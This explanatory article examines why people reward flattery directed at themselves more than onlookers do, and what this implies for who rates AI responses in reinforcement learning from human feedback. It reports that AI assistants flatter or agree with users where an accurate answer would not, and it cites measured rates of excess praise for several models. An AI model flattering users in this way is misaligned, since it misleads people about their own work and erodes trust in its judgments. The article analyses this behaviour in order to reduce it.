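# Why human evaluators reward flattery aimed at themselves, and what follows for feedback design

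## How a person's rating becomes training, and who that person is

Companies that build AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, train them partly on human ratings. People score or compare the assistant's responses, and training makes the better-rated kind of response more common. Assistants trained this way tend to agree with their users and praise them even when an accurate answer would do neither, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The ratings may be part of the cause. People like flattery, and there is reason to think they like it more when they receive it than when they watch someone else receive it. In many rating schemes, the rater is the person the assistant is talking to.

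Suppose a user asks an assistant what it thinks of their plan for a sock subscription business. The plan is weak because each customer would cost more to win than they would ever pay. The assistant produces two responses that explain this problem in the same words and suggest the same fix, but response A also opens by telling the user that they have a rare instinct for business, which nothing in the plan supports. Someone then picks the better response, and that choice feeds into training. The rater could be the user, or a contractor who has never met the user and reads the exchange a week later. The company could also ask the contractor to imagine that the plan was their own.

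### From a choice to a changed model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual three-step method for training on such picks, as applied to InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the assistant learns to imitate those answers. Next, people rank several responses to the same prompt, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer. Finally, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT, this last step used about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels, so the reward model applied whatever it had learned from its raters without human correction.

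The reward model has to turn choices into numbers, and the standard tool for that is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in two moves. Give each response a positive strength p, and let the chance that A beats B be A's share of the two strengths, pA/(pA + pB). Then write each strength as e raised to a score r. The share becomes

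P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

and r is the reward score. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the gap matters: adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

Here is the arithmetic for the sock business, with invented numbers. A hundred raters see the pair and 60 of them choose A. Training starts with both scores at zero, so the reward model predicts 50%. Each choice of A pushes the gap up in proportion to 1 − P, the probability the model had given to the other outcome. Each choice of B pushes it down in proportion to P. The pushes cancel when 60 × (1 − P) = 40 × P, so P settles at 0.6, and inverting the formula gives rA − rB = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Since the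 responses differ only in the compliment, 0.41 is what the compliment pays. (In practice most pairs get a single rater, and the reward model pools what many similar pairs have in common.)

Reinforcement learning can then magnify that gap, turning a modest majority among raters into something close to a fixed habit in the model. InstructGPT's training maximized the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the assistant's earlier behavior, scaled by a coefficient β. If the assistant began equally likely to give A or B, the objective peaks when the odds of A against B equal exp(0.41/β). With β = 1, the assistant ends up giving the compliment 60% of the time, the same as the raters' split. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1 and it gives the compliment 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the peak, and the compliment is only one of the things in a response that affect its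 reward.

Collecting more ratings averages out some errors, but not a liking for compliments. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which fitted the same formula to people's choices between short video clips, allowed for raters who make mistakes at a constant rate. Those mistakes affect A and B equally, whereas a liking for compliments favors the flattering response every time, so more data only measures it more precisely. A more accurate reward model doesn't help either. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Anthropic's reward models, when trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, predicted raters' choices with well-calibrated probabilities, though they also found failures once training pushed scores much higher. If raters enjoy flattery, a well-calibrated model of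 their choices will score flattery as highly as their preference for it warrants. The reward model also receives only the prompt and the response, so it can't take into account whether the person who chose A was the person A praised.

### Flattery, agreement and praise that the work has earned

Psychologists use a broader term, ingratiation, for human behavior meant to make a particular person like the one who performs it. It includes flattering people, agreeing with them and doing them favors. Flattery is praise of a person or their work that is given to please. It may exceed what the speaker believes or what the facts support, but it needn't be false. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes how a flatterer often inflates a partial truth or leaves out the faults.

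These definitions depend on motive, which makes them awkward to apply to software. Du and colleagues attribute AI sycophancy to training data and optimization, whereas human sycophancy serves the flatterer's own interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) still uses the language of motive, defining sycophancy as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. A definition based on behavior is easier to check: sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user where an accurate answer would not. Researchers haven't settled on one wording, and *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes the term's meaning as contested, particularly for warmth and validation, which are sometimes the right response.

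Sharma and colleagues also asked five AI assistants from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. When the user added one sentence saying that they had written the text, or that they really liked it, the assistants' comments on the same text were often more positive.

Sycophantic agreement is easier to identify than sycophantic praise, because factual questions have a right answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) classifies responses by whether the model agrees with the user and whether its answer is correct. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model agrees, the agreement is genuine. If the user believes it is 5, agreement is sycophantic, provided the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested a wrong answer. Without that condition, ignorance would count as sycophancy. A rating scheme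 that punished all agreement would penalize correct answers too. In several open models, the researchers could also increase or decrease sycophantic agreement by altering the model's internal activations, with little effect on genuine agreement or praise. Reducing either sycophantic agreement or sycophantic praise may therefore leave the other in place.

Praise can't be checked against an answer key, so *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much praise a response contains and how much is warranted by the quality of the work and the person's expected ability, then counts only the excess. Congratulations that suit a five-year-old who has done a simple sum would be excessive for an engineer. On this measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's responses and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's contained excess praise. The subject made a large difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose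 rate was 1.3% on economics exam questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. Feedback on a business plan is probably closer to moral reasoning, since it is a matter of judgment and the user is personally invested in the plan. The measure relies on human judgments of what counts as excessive, and two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

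*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test. A response is sycophantic only if the user has given some cue about what they believe or how they see themselves, the response moves toward that cue, and the movement makes the response less honest or rigorous, for example by dropping a needed correction. Warmth, empathy and genuine agreement don't count as sycophancy. Response A is a borderline case. It moves toward what the user hopes to hear but keeps every word of the criticism, so it is sycophantic only if the compliment leaves the user thinking better of the plan than they should. Response A clearly fails the subtraction method, because nothing in the plan warranted the praise. A rater who picks A may be rewarding harmless kindness or a small distortion, and the recorded choice is the same either way.

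### Who does the choosing

An addressed user is the person who wrote the prompt. A third-party rater judges a response to somebody else's prompt. A role-playing rater does too, but judges it as if they had written the prompt themselves. The papers on the best-known collection schemes don't sort their raters this way, so readers have to check who wrote the prompts.

The thumbs-up button is the clearest case of users rating responses addressed to them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a version with heart reactions, in which a response that gets a heart from the user counts as a positive example for training. The user isn't comparing two responses, so the reward is closer to a predicted chance of a heart than to the result of a comparison. Timing also matters, because people typically press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are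 common, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in live use.

On public voting sites, the person who asks the question also judges the answers. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over three million a year or so later. The site ranks whole models with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models apply to single responses. Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote, but flattery can still influence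 it because visitors know when an answer is praising their own question.

In Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker conversations, the paid raters were also the users the model was addressing. As Bai and colleagues describe the task, each worker wrote their own messages to the model, saw two replies at every turn, and chose the one to continue with. The researchers instructed them to ask whether a reply was a reasonable attempt to "directly help me". These workers supplied roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. (In a separate set of conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.) They weren't quite ordinary users, though. The researchers suggested things to try, such as pasting in an encyclopedia article and asking questions about it, and a worker who invents a business plan to fill a paid session has less at stake than someone with a loan application due.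 Flattery about an invented plan would probably please less. The workers also had instructions not to reward false statements, although the researchers didn't expect them to check many facts.

In OpenAI's InstructGPT, also from 2022, the labelers mostly acted as third-party raters. The reward model's training set held 26,584 prompts from customers and 6,623 that the labelers had written themselves, so about four in five came from strangers. Ouyang and colleagues say that the labelers were "not the users who generated the prompts" and had to infer what the user wanted. They acknowledge that a labeler may misjudge what the writer meant. Evidence from another task suggests that this risk is real. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels for the emotions in a post with the writer's own labels and found none to fair agreement, with kappa between 0 and 0.45.

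None of these schemes is a clear example of role-playing. The closest is the instruction to labelers in InstructGPT's final evaluations to settle borderline cases by asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". This puts the labeler in the user's position, but only when the other criteria don't settle the case, and nobody had praised the labeler's own work.

Neither 2022 scheme is current, and the two can't show by themselves whether taking part in a conversation changes how a person rates it. Anthropic's researchers, reading the crowdworkers' conversations from outside, agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, while InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Neither figure isolates the effect of flattery, and the projects also differed in their prompts, models, instructions and selection of raters. The people in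 the conversation may have been responding to something that outsiders didn't feel, but those differences could also explain the gap. Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers review each other's conversations, and concluded that agreement between author and reviewer was a poor guide to quality, partly because harder topics produced more disagreement.

Du and colleagues point out that a conversation with an AI assistant usually has no audience. People often flatter each other in front of bystanders, in meetings or classrooms, and the bystanders can show their disapproval. Without bystanders, it matters more than it might seem who does the rating. If the user being complimented is also the only rater, the reward model is trained without any observer's opinion of the compliment. A third-party rater supplies that opinion.

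Moving the rating from addressed users to third parties reduces the reward for flattery only if third parties favor it less. In the sock business example, addressed users who split 60 to 40 for the compliment give it a reward of 0.41. If third-party raters split 50 to 50 on the same pair, the reward is zero, and reinforcement learning has nothing to magnify. If they also split 60 to 40, the reward would stay the same, and the company would have risked misreading its users without reducing flattery.

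## Experiments comparing flattered people with onlookers

Decades before anyone trained an AI model on ratings, psychologists were testing whether onlookers favor flattery less than its recipients do. In the basic experiment, a flatterer praises one person, the target, and another person, the observer, sees or reads the same words. Both then rate the flatterer, usually for likability or sincerity. The target-observer gap is the amount flattery raises the target's rating minus the amount it raises the observer's.

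Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* mentions two ways to measure how ingratiation affects its targets. Researchers can compare people who meet an ingratiator with people who meet someone who isn't ingratiating, or with people who watch the ingratiator interact with somebody else. The first comparison shows how much flattery increases targets' liking for the flatterer. The best-known experiments used the second, which shows whether targets like the flatterer more than onlookers do, but not whether the flattery made onlookers like the flatterer more or less.

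### The same flattery from two positions

Edward Jones, who wrote an influential 1964 book on ingratiation, later worked with Stires and other colleagues on *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders* (1968), which had people in both positions judge an ingratiator. Hamilton (1983), in the master's thesis *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context*, reports that bystanders were more sensitive than targets to the ingratiator's insincerity. Hamilton therefore used only bystanders in his own experiment, to avoid what he called "vanity-induced blindness". Noticing insincerity is only part of a rating, though, because a bystander who sees through a compliment may still find the speaker pleasant or the compliment kind.

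In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) compared flattered people with onlookers in a sales setting. They ran several experiments on when people suspect a salesperson of having an ulterior motive. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, the experiments varied whether the salesperson complimented the customer before or after the purchase. The motive is obvious before the purchase, because the salesperson still wants the sale, but harder to see afterward.

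When the motive was obvious, both targets and observers took it into account in judging the salesperson. When it was less obvious, targets rated the salesperson as more sincere than observers did. The researchers attributed this gap to attention, reasoning that targets were mentally busy while observers were free to think. According to Chen Xing, reminding busy targets of ulterior motives in a task unrelated to the sale made them more suspicious, and priming observers with unrelated ideas could keep them from becoming suspicious. The gap therefore depended on the situation, and an obvious motive was enough to close it.

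Kelley Main found targets who were much less trusting. In the first study of her thesis, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, people read scenarios in which a salesperson flattered a customer before or after a purchase. They responded negatively when the flattery came before the purchase. When it came after, they still responded more negatively than the situation warranted, even though the salesperson had little left to gain. Main then published related work with Darren Dahl and Peter Darke. Florida State University (2007) describes three experiments in which 102 participants, 37 men and 65 women, bought sunglasses at a kiosk from clerks who flattered them.

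Main's results are compatible with Campbell and Kirmani's, though they seem to conflict. Campbell and Kirmani found that targets trusted the salesperson more than observers did when the compliment came late. Those targets could still have trusted the salesperson less than they would have without a compliment. Main's studies were about targets, so they can't measure the gap between targets and observers, but they do show that the person receiving a compliment sometimes penalizes it.

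Later researchers cite Vonk's *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002) for the gap in liking between targets of flattery and observers, and their summaries agree on its direction. Cavazza (2016), in *When political candidates "go positive"*, reports that observers inferred insincerity and so tended to evaluate the ingratiator less favorably than targets did. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, cite the same paper as showing that observers are more likely than recipients to attribute cynical motives to flatterers, and that flatterers gain credibility. In an encyclopedia entry that lists the 2002 paper among its few references, Vonk writes more loosely that observers tend to notice ingratiation quickly, whereas targets are less suspicious. None of these summaries gives the size of the gap, which would matter a great deal to a company deciding who should rate its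 assistant.

### The missing control

In her 2016 paper, the social psychologist Nicoletta Cavazza objected that the studies by Campbell and Kirmani and by Vonk "did not include a neutral control condition". They could therefore show that flattery works less well on observers than on targets, but not whether it works better on observers than saying nothing.

Suppose that targets rate a flatterer 5.5 out of 7 and observers rate the same flatterer 4.8. If observers would have given 4.5 to a speaker who didn't flatter, flattery raised their rating by 0.3 points. If they would have given that speaker 5.0, flattery lowered it by 0.2 points. The difference between targets and observers is 0.7 points in both cases.

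The objection also affects the size of the gap. Let T and O stand for the average ratings that targets and observers give, with f for a speaker who flatters and 0 for one who doesn't. Then

target-observer gap = (Tf − T0) − (Of − O0)

An experiment without a control measures only Tf − Of, which equals the gap only if targets and observers would give the same rating to a speaker who didn't flatter anyone (T0 = O0). They might not, because people may warm slightly to someone who is talking to them, even before any compliment. Without a control, that warmth would be counted as an effect of flattery.

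Comparisons between two AI responses don't have this weakness. In the sock business example, response B is the control, since it lacks only the compliment. Both responses address the user, so any pleasure in being addressed benefits both equally and doesn't affect the choice. A thumbs-up on a single response has no such control.

Cavazza's own experiment included a control condition and used a political setting. Ninety-two Italian students read a passage of about 200 words from a speech by a fictitious candidate. In one version the candidate called a rival "an upright and smart person", and in the control version this praise was left out. The students were onlookers because the praise was for somebody else. On a seven-point scale, they gave the candidate an average of 4.76 with the praise and 4.27 without it. They rated the candidate as more trustworthy when the praise was included, but not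 reliably more competent. The praise didn't directly change how likely they said they were to vote for the candidate, though the rise in trust was associated with a greater willingness to do so. It also didn't make the speech seem more manipulative or hypocritical.

So observers can reward praise for another person. But this was an unusually favorable case, because a candidate who praises a rival seems to be acting against their own interest, which people tend to take as a sign of honesty. An assistant that praises its user doesn't seem to be doing that. Cavazza also acknowledges a flaw in the control. She had deleted the whole sentence containing the praise, and that sentence also said that the rival would agree about the need for change. Readers may have been responding to that suggestion of common ground.

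### Praise for an audience

Two later experiments, reported in *Captatio Benevolentiae* (Cavazza and Guidetti, 2018), come closer to ordinary flattery because the speaker praises the people whose support he wants. In the first, 63 students imagined watching a video of a candidate for student representative and read part of his speech. One group read that he was speaking in their own department and had always valued its students. Another group read the same compliment addressed to philosophy students, and no participant studied philosophy. A control group read the speech with no compliment and no department named.

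Targets gave the candidate an average rating of 5.31 out of 7, observers 4.98 and the control group 4.61. Compared with the control group, ratings were 0.70 points higher among targets and 0.37 points higher among observers, roughly half the difference. But only the difference between targets and the control group was statistically significant, so the results are about equally consistent with observers responding like targets and with observers responding like people who heard no flattery. With around 21 students in each group, the experiment was unlikely to distinguish these possibilities. Observers also showed no more suspicion than anyone else. The researchers acknowledged that some participants may not have noticed which department the candidate was visiting.

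The second experiment dealt with most of these problems. A candidate for national office spoke either to university students or to farmers, and in each case he did or didn't open with a compliment. The compliment, which praised the audience's creativity and intelligence, used the same words for both audiences. All the readers were students, so they were targets when he spoke to students and observers when he spoke to farmers. Of the 175 who took part, 41 couldn't say afterward whom the candidate had been addressing, and Cavazza and Guidetti excluded them. The remaining 134 gave these average ratings:

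| Audience of the speech | With flattery | Without flattery | Gain from flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students (readers are targets) | 4.52 | 4.27 | 0.25 |
| Farmers (readers are observers) | 4.34 | 4.02 | 0.32 |

Flattery raised the candidate's rating overall (p = 0.046), and the researchers found no sign that the rise depended on whom he flattered (p = 0.74). Suspicion didn't vary either.

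The table also shows how leaving out a control can mislead. Flattery raised ratings slightly more among observers than among targets. But if the researchers had collected only the ratings of the flattering speeches, they would have found targets 0.18 points above observers, which looks like a small target-observer gap. That difference was already present without flattery, when students preferred the candidate by 0.25 points if he was talking to students. This preference was itself only borderline (p = 0.050), and Cavazza and Guidetti note that their readers may just have liked politicians who pay attention to young people. The earlier experiments could not separate this kind of difference from the effect of flattery.

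This result does not rule out a gap between targets and observers. Each cell of the table has about 34 readers, so the difference between the two gains has a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points in either direction. Targets could have gained half a point more than observers, and the experiment might well have missed it. The observers' gain of 0.32 points is also uncertain, because in groups this small it could easily be chance when taken alone. The significant result comes from pooling targets and observers.

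The targets were also not praised personally. They read a compliment to university students in general, from an invented politician, in a speech that they had to imagine hearing. Praise is much more personal when a user shows an assistant a business plan and is told that they have a rare instinct for business. If the gap between targets and observers comes from what it's like to be praised oneself, this experiment would tend to understate it. The observers were in much the same position as a contractor who rates chat transcripts, since they read words meant for strangers and had nothing at stake. The experiment is therefore better evidence about third-party raters than about users who are flattered themselves.

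### When observers turn against the flatterer

Observers in other experiments were much less forgiving. *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998) reports five experiments on how people judge someone who is pleasant to superiors. In the first two, an actor who was likable toward superiors and dislikable toward subordinates, a pattern Vonk calls "licking upward-kicking downward", came across as extremely dislikable and slimy. The third showed that pleasantness toward a superior makes people suspect an ulterior motive, and that unpleasantness toward a subordinate confirms the suspicion. In the fourth, people misperceived the actor's behavior to fit the pattern, seeing it as more likable toward superiors than it was. In the fifth, they picked up the pattern no matter how much time they had to process it.

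The strongest reactions occurred only when the actor behaved unpleasantly as well as pleasantly, so they don't show what observers think of flattery alone. A smaller study, *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (Vonk, 1999), comes closer to testing that. In it, 129 people rated how favorable 20 behaviors were when directed at a superior or a subordinate. They rated likable behaviors less favorably when the recipient was a superior, but this is a much milder reaction than finding the actor slimy.

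Observers' dislike can also affect how they treat a colleague. *'I disdain the company of flatterers!'* (2023) linked ostracizing a coworker to seeing them ingratiate themselves, based on a survey conducted in stages and two experiments with written scenarios. The paper's explanation is that employees compare themselves with the ingratiator. Unlike someone reading a stranger's conversation with an assistant, coworkers often compete for the same raises and promotions.

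Rogers and colleagues focused on the leader who receives the flattery. They ran seven main studies and six supplementary ones with 4,612 participants in all. In a pilot survey of 105 professionals in Singapore, 72 had seen a coworker flatter their supervisor. Of those 72, 39% had seen the flatterer receive a favor, such as a raise or help with a promotion, and 39% thought the supervisor didn't realize what the compliments were for.

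The first main study asked 181 academics to imagine a conference at which a doctoral student flatters a senior professor, then asks the professor to review the student's research statement and put in a good word with the hiring committee. Participants rated the professor as more naive, and academia as less fair, when the professor agreed than when the professor refused (2.44 against 1.91 for naivety on a seven-point scale). Ratings of the professor's competence rose by 0.41 points after a refusal and hardly changed after the professor agreed. Ratings of warmth rose by about a point after the professor agreed and fell by half a point after a refusal.

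In the second study, the observers believed they were competing against the flatterer for a $10 bonus. Each of the 164 laboratory participants prepared a one-minute presentation, then saw a transcript in which their supposed competitor told the experimenter "You must be really smart!" and asked for tips on how to win. The experimenter gave the tips in some transcripts and refused in others. Participants who saw the experimenter give tips rated the experimenter as more naive (2.69 against 1.89) and the laboratory as less fair (4.10 against 5.17), and they were less willing to sign up for another study with the same experimenter. They also rated the experimenter as warmer and no less competent.

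The competitor and the student flattered in every version, and only whether the flattery paid off changed, so these results don't show that observers punish flattery itself. On their own, the first two studies also can't show that flattery made the favor look bad, because giving one competitor private tips is unfair with or without a compliment. Rogers and colleagues addressed this in their fourth study by comparing favors that followed flattery with favors granted for other reasons. They conclude overall that observers often see a leader who rewards a flatterer as having naively fallen for it, and that the leader's reputation for competence suffers. In AI feedback, the counterpart of that leader is the user who presses thumbs-up after a compliment. A third-party rater who thinks the user gullible can't record that opinion, because the form covers only the response.

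Observers can also react in two ways at once. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta (2013) ran four experiments, set in a shop, on people who witness a seemingly sincere compliment to someone else. In an example from HKUST's summary of the work (2016), a salesperson tells another customer that they have fantastic fashion sense. A compliment after the purchase counts as sincere because the salesperson no longer has a sale to win.

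Observers tended to evaluate the salesperson positively when they considered their answer, but their spontaneous reaction was negative. Chan and Sengupta attribute the negative reaction to the envy observers feel when they compare themselves with the person who got the compliment. NTU's *Flattery will get you everything*, a first-person account of the research, reports that just imagining the scene produced this reaction, and that the dislike extended to the customer as well as the salesperson. The envy could also benefit the shop by leading observers to act as the salesperson would have wanted.

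A rater who reads two responses on an ordinary form and picks the better one is giving a deliberate judgment, and Chan and Sengupta's results suggest that an observer's deliberate judgment of apparently sincere praise can be favorable. Raters working quickly through hundreds of pairs might show more of their spontaneous reaction, but these experiments didn't test that. Envy also depends on comparing oneself with someone else. A shopper can easily compare their own clothes with another customer's, but a contractor who has never thought of starting a business has little reason to envy praise for a sock subscription. Using third-party raters in the hope that they will resent compliments to other people is therefore probably unwise.

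### Less reward, or none

There is little evidence that observers generally don't reward flattery. The experiments usually cited for this lacked the control condition needed to show it. In all three of Cavazza's experiments, two of them with Guidetti, observers rated the speaker higher on average with the praise than without it. None of the three is decisive, because the first used praise for a rival and had a flawed control, and the other two were small. Hostility is clearest toward a flatterer who also mistreats subordinates or competes with the observer, and those conditions are rare when a contractor reads a stranger's chat.

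The weaker claim, that observers reward flattery less than targets do, is better supported. Campbell and Kirmani found the gap in judgments of sincerity, Vonk found it in judgments of the flatterer, and Jones and colleagues found a matching difference in who notices insincerity. Gordon's pooled analysis of such experiments, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (1996), also found that the effect of ingratiation depended on whether the judge was its target or an observer. Cavazza and Guidetti's second experiment is the main evidence against the claim, but it had weak targets and too few readers to rule out a sizable gap.

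The gap between targets and observers isn't constant, however. Campbell and Kirmani found that it disappeared when the motive was so obvious that targets became suspicious too. Cavazza and Guidetti found no gap when neither group became more suspicious. The gap may be largest between these cases, when there is a motive but only observers notice it. This is a guess that fits the results, since no experiment here varied the motive across that whole range.

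Whether onlookers like flattery less than the flattered person does, or not at all, makes a big difference to training. Suppose third-party raters like the sock business compliment half as much as addressed users did, and choose it 55 times in 100 instead of 60. The reward for the compliment falls from 0.41 to ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β = 1, which holds the assistant close to its earlier behavior, the assistant gives the compliment 55% of the time instead of 60%. With β = 0.1, which lets its behavior change more, it still gives the compliment 88% of the time, down from 98%.

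## Experiments on why the flattered person is less sceptical

Targets like flatterers more than observers do, and whether a third-party rater, a delay or a warning would reduce the reward for flattery depends on why. Psychologists have suggested that people want to think well of themselves, that they like those who seem to like them, and that they are too busy during a conversation to be suspicious. In each of these explanations, something other than the merits of the praise raises the target's rating of the flatterer. A more innocent possibility is that targets know things about themselves that observers don't.

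The motive behind a compliment is usually unclear, which makes these effects possible. Cavazza lists four ways to read one: the speaker is being kind, wants something, is following convention, or means it. Observers can choose among the same four readings, but only the target gains from choosing the last, because it lets them think better of themselves and believe the speaker admires them.

### The wish to think well of oneself

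Vonk's 2002 paper *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, one of the main sources for the target-observer gap, names this explanation in its title. According to the trade magazine ISHN, Vonk ran a series of experiments with college students, who generally liked the people who complimented them even when they doubted the praise. Vonk attributed this to compliments being pleasant to receive, even for someone who suspects they aren't quite accurate. The magazine lists mood, self-esteem and a desire to like the person paying the compliment as probable influences.

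That result shows that belief matters less to liking a flatterer than one might expect, since even the students who doubted the compliments were moved by them. It doesn't show where the good feeling comes from, though. To find out, an experimenter has to vary how much people need the praise.

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta had participants read an advertisement for a new department store that praised its readers' sense of style. Participants overwhelmingly recognized this as flattery meant to sell clothes, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*. In one experiment, some participants wrote about a part of their personality they would like to change, and others wrote about a trait they valued. Self-criticism strengthened the flattery's effect on their quick reactions to the store, and self-affirmation weakened it. The self-affirmation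 group wrote before seeing the flattery, as HKUST notes, and their quick evaluations of the store were lower than those of people who had skipped the task.

This is good evidence that flattery works partly by satisfying people's wish to think well of themselves. A change in general mood would not easily explain the result, since people who have just been thinking about their own virtues should feel kinder toward a store, not cooler. But every participant was a target of the flattery, so the experiment did not test observers. It takes a small further inference to conclude that observers respond less because the praise does nothing for their own self-esteem.

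If the explanation is right, some users will reward flattery more than others. Someone who shows an assistant the sock business plan the day after a bank rejected it would probably reward the compliment more than someone whose last business did well.

### Liking returned for liking

People tend to like those who like them, and a compliment is a sign of being liked. *The surprising power of giving a compliment back* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) describes four experiments on answering a compliment with another ("I love your outfit, too") instead of a simple "thank you". People typically judged the returned compliment less sincere, but it generally built more rapport, even when they recognized that it might be somewhat strategic.

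Returned liking would explain this, but so would the wish to think well of oneself, because the reply also praises the outfit. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need one speaker who shows liking for the listener without praising anything, and another who gives praise without showing any liking.

The department store comes close to the second kind of speaker. Its printed leaflet used the same words for every reader, so it couldn't express liking for any one of them, and the flattery still worked. Chan and Sengupta remarked on how impersonal it was. Flattery can therefore work without returned liking. Returned liking may still add to the effect in a conversation, where an assistant can tell the user how much it enjoyed reading the plan without praising the plan. A third-party rater has no reason to return liking meant for someone else.

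### Suspicion takes effort

On the third account, people feel the pleasure of a compliment quickly and consider the speaker's motive later, if at all. In a conversation they may never consider it, because they also have to listen, work out a reply and think about how they are coming across. Campbell and Kirmani's sales experiments remain the best test, because a reminder of ulterior motives made even busy targets suspicious. Those targets evidently could see through the salesperson when prompted.

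Chan and Sengupta's leaflet experiments support the same conclusion. Some participants had five seconds to answer each question and others had as long as they liked. According to HKUST, the hurried group rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more positively. Both groups received the same flattery, so the difference came from how long they had to answer.

Time pressure had the opposite effect on observers, however. NTU reports that in Chan and Sengupta's later work on overheard compliments, students answering under time pressure reacted negatively to the salesperson, while those who could take their time reacted positively. If time pressure only prevented suspicion, hurried observers should have been more favourable to the salesperson too. It seems more likely to leave people with their first reaction, which is pleasure for the target and something closer to envy for the observer.

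The two papers aren't directly comparable, because the leaflet was blatant flattery and the overheard compliment seemed sincere. Still, they suggest that rushing raters could widen the target-observer gap by raising targets' ratings and lowering observers'. A user who taps thumbs-up while leaving a conversation is in much the same position as the five-second group.

### Seeing through a compliment and liking its source anyway

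Chan and Sengupta's main claim was that people can hold two attitudes toward a flatterer at once. The implicit attitude is their automatic first reaction. The explicit attitude is the considered one they form after discounting the compliment for its ulterior motive. The researchers argued that this correction doesn't erase the first reaction, which continues to influence people.

The researchers tested the idea by having participants choose between a coupon for the store that had flattered them and one for another store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose right after reading, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, barely more than the 50% expected if flattery had no effect. Of a separate group who chose three days later, 80% took it. The researchers interpreted this to mean that, by then, participants found it harder to recall their reasons for discounting the flattery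 but still had the pleasant association.

In another experiment, participants learned unwelcome facts about the store, such as high prices and a limited range of clothes. This lowered their considered opinion of the store but not their quick reaction to it. Scientific American adds that quick reactions predicted better than considered opinions whether people said they would shop there or join the store's club.

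The researchers measured implicit attitudes by making people answer quickly, but a hurried answer isn't necessarily unconscious. The samples may also have been small. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* mentions 55 students in one of the studies, and if the coupon experiment was about that size, a difference of 26 percentage points would only just be statistically significant.

If the account holds, warning raters about flattery may not help much. A warning gives them information that the leaflet's readers had already worked out. It can improve their considered judgment without changing their quick reaction, so its value depends on which of the two ends up in the data. Paid raters who compare two responses at leisure, with written instructions, have time to apply a warning, unlike users who press a heart in half a second.

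The coupon result is also evidence against delaying ratings, since flattery was more effective after a wait. But the participants who came back after three days chose from memory. A user who rates a response a week later would normally reread it, compliment included, and have another chance to discount the flattery.

In a brain-imaging experiment, people again recognized flattery without turning against its source. Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2023), in *Sincere praise and flattery*, analyzed data from 31 students in Japan who searched grids of L's for a single T. After each attempt, one of three colored faces appeared on the screen. The sincere face commented "Excellent! Nice" on a fast answer and "Excellent! But slow" on a slow one. The flattering face commented "Excellent! Nice" at any speed, and the third face displayed only a row of X's. The students did 90 practice trials to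 learn which face did what, then 144 more in the scanner.

The students recognised the flattery. On an eight-point scale, they reported feeling more flattered by the flattering face than by the other two, and they considered its feedback less dependent on their performance than the sincere face's. They still liked it more than the face with the X's and were more pleased by its feedback. They liked the sincere face most, and its feedback pleased them most. Its advantage in liking was smaller among students who scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking praise (r = −0.42).

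The scans showed a similar but weaker pattern. The right nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, responded more strongly to sincere praise than to flattery, but neither response differed reliably from the response to the X's. The scans therefore don't show that flattery was rewarding in itself.

The row of X's is also a poor stand-in for a neutral remark, because people might prefer any intelligible words to gibberish. And the flattery was often roughly right, since the students found the correct answer about 87% of the time in those trials. The results still show that people can know which source flatters them and like it better than one that tells them nothing. Praise that depended on performance also ranked above praise that didn't, which is encouraging for AI companies. It suggests that users might prefer a response that compliments only the sound part of a business plan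 to one that praises all of it, even when the plan is their own.

### Targets may simply know more

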